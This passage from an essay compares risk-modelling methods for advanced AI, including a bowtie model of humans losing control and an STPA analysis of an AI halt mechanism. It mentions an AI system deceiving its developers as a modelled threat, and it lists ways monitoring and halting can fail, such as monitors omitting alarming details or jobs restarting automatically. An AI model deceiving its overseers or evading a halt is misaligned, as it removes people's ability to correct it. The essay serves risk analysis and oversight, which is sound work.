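A regulator could then limit the probability of a given loss, and require an audit or a pause if a model exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit were a 5% chance that expected losses exceed $1 billion a year. By the simulated experts' estimates, small-firm ransomware would exceed it, but would pass if the loss figure were $2 billion. The decision depends on the upper tail, which Murray and colleagues consider especially hard for experts to estimate.

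Larger networks also need many more probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poor at modeling a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds* presents the approach as a path forward and leaves other researchers to build a network large enough to set real thresholds.

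### A bowtie model of losing control

A bowtie diagram places an accident in the middle, with a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. A bowtie model from June 2026 puts the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%. It has six threats, each with two or three barriers:

P(loss of control) = Σ P(threat) × (product of its barriers' failure probabilities)

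The threat of an AI system deceiving its developers has a probability of 0.2. The barriers are training the system to accept correction (which fails with probability 0.6), monitoring it (0.5), and methods for aligning more capable systems (0.45). Multiplying these four probabilities gives 2.7%. The six products add up to 12.4%, and the simulation gives slightly more because some input ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

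The modellers took these inputs from books, surveys and reports, and often inferred a figure where the source gave none. None of the inputs is a measured failure rate. Some sources were themselves estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the model's agreement with expert surveys is not independent support for it.

The 90% interval runs from 11.3% to 14.4%. In relative terms, that is narrower than the interval for a diesel generator failing to start, which is based on 61,363 recorded demands. The interval is narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high and low values largely cancel out. Setting every input to the bottom of the modellers' own range would give 4%, and setting every input to the top would give 30%. The result would also rise if the barriers tended to fail together, reaching 38% with the central inputs and the strongest dependence those inputs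 allow.

Even the model's ranking of the barriers is doubtful. Of the barrier groups the modellers tested, alignment methods had the largest effect, changing the result by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. But the modellers did not test limits on computing power and model size as a group. Like alignment methods, these limits protect against three of the six threats, and by the model's figures they would change the result by about 11.5%.

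The four approaches use these kinds of input:

| Approach | Measured or counted | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI | Test results, where available | Likelihood and severity of each pathway |
| Cyberattack models | Benchmark scores, reported losses, some shares of attacks | Gangs, attempts, most step probabilities, effect of AI |
| Bayesian network for thresholds | Could include tests and incidents | Probably most of the probability tables |
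| Bowtie model | None | All threats, barriers and severities |

### Checking the models

A risk model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs that might be related. The small-firm ransomware model has ten inputs that AI could change, which makes 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the inputs as independent, which they think is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating 45 relationships from almost no data could add as much uncertainty as it removes, which is a reason to keep risk models small.

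Experts at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, or on how to validate the resulting model. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest running controlled trials of single steps and checking whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. The second check tests only consistency, so a model could pass it and still be wrong.

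A model of a few selected scenarios gives only a lower bound on the total risk. That may be enough to show that a danger deserves attention. But to confirm that the total is below some limit, a regulator needs an upper bound, which none of these models provides.

Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to ask for such models. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for providers of the most advanced models to model and estimate "systemic" risks using "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define those methods, and researchers have no consensus on what they are. California's law defines the harm more specifically, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but also leaves most of the method open. Two companies could therefore follow the rules and produce estimates that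 can't be compared.

### Whether the rankings are useful

Supporters of these models mostly defend them as a way to organise evidence and compare options. This is close to the Lewis panel's advice to draw the trees even where data are poor. When a model is written down, other people can see which assumption to dispute. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give different estimates of annual damage but still rank the same safeguard above another. That agreement is good evidence only if the models have different inputs, because models based on the same experts and benchmarks can share mistakes.

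Whether a model can produce a ranking also depends on its structure. In the ransomware model, the gang must succeed at all nine steps, so halving the probability of any step halves the total, and the diagram alone cannot show a firm which step to defend. The firm also needs to know how far each defence would lower a step's probability and what it would cost. It needs to know about other routes too, since a gang that can't exploit a vulnerability may buy a stolen password. Reactor analysts got useful rankings from WASH-1400 partly because its trees contained many routes to a meltdown, with different frequencies.

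### Guarantees for the worst events

Some researchers would rely less on probabilities for the worst outcomes. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. A nuclear regulator, for example, can require a plant to withstand the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe, however unlikely.

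Engineers base such requirements on a design they understand, but Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that current AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees. They call for research into systems whose safety developers can prove. For now, firm requirements are more practical for the equipment around the model. For example, a rule might say that a dangerous experiment must run on machines with no outside connection, and inspectors can check for cables and radios without understanding the model.

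WASH-1400's finding about small pipe breaks at Surry is a reason to keep the probabilities alongside firm requirements. A firm requirement protects against the event it was designed for, and a risk model can help show whether that was the right event.

### Accidents in which no part breaks

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, has a more basic objection. She argues that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between parts that all work as designed, so adding up component failures misses them. A standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. In the probable sequence of events, each part behaved much as its designers expected: the landing legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered this as a touchdown, and the software shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

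Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information they receive. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case could arise.

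Applied to an AI halt mechanism, these questions cover failures that can happen without a broken component. An operator might not order a halt because a monitor's summary left out the alarming part. A halt might interrupt an agent halfway through changing a database and leave the database unusable. A halt might also end too soon because another program automatically restarts the job.

Analysts who use PRA can reply that their trees can include more than broken parts. WASH-1400 included operators' mistakes, and an analyst who thinks of the lander's false signal can put it in a fault tree. STPA also produces no frequencies, so a team that finds 200 dangerous commands still has to decide which to deal with first. Touzet and colleagues treat STPA as one of several ways to build scenarios, whose likelihood analysts can then estimate. That seems the best use of STPA for AI, where finding the scenarios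 is often harder than multiplying the probabilities. But STPA does not supply the missing data, and a team using it can still overlook an interaction.

### How a number can be misused

A model with many inputs set by judgment is easy to bias, even unintentionally. If a developer lowered each of the nine step probabilities in the ransomware model by a fifth, the estimated loss would fall by 87%. Most of the changes would be within the published ranges, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might accept them all.

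Safety engineers have seen similar problems with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. The paper criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on testing a finished model before release. It argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers controlled hazards throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests. An AI risk model written just before release could become the same kind of formality.

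Independent review would protect against such misuse better than refusing to produce numbers. Workshop participants wanted outside evaluators to challenge developers' models and opposed letting one organisation both help build a model and audit it. Reviewers would need to see every input and its source, but publishing a detailed attack scenario could help attackers. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest publishing general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.
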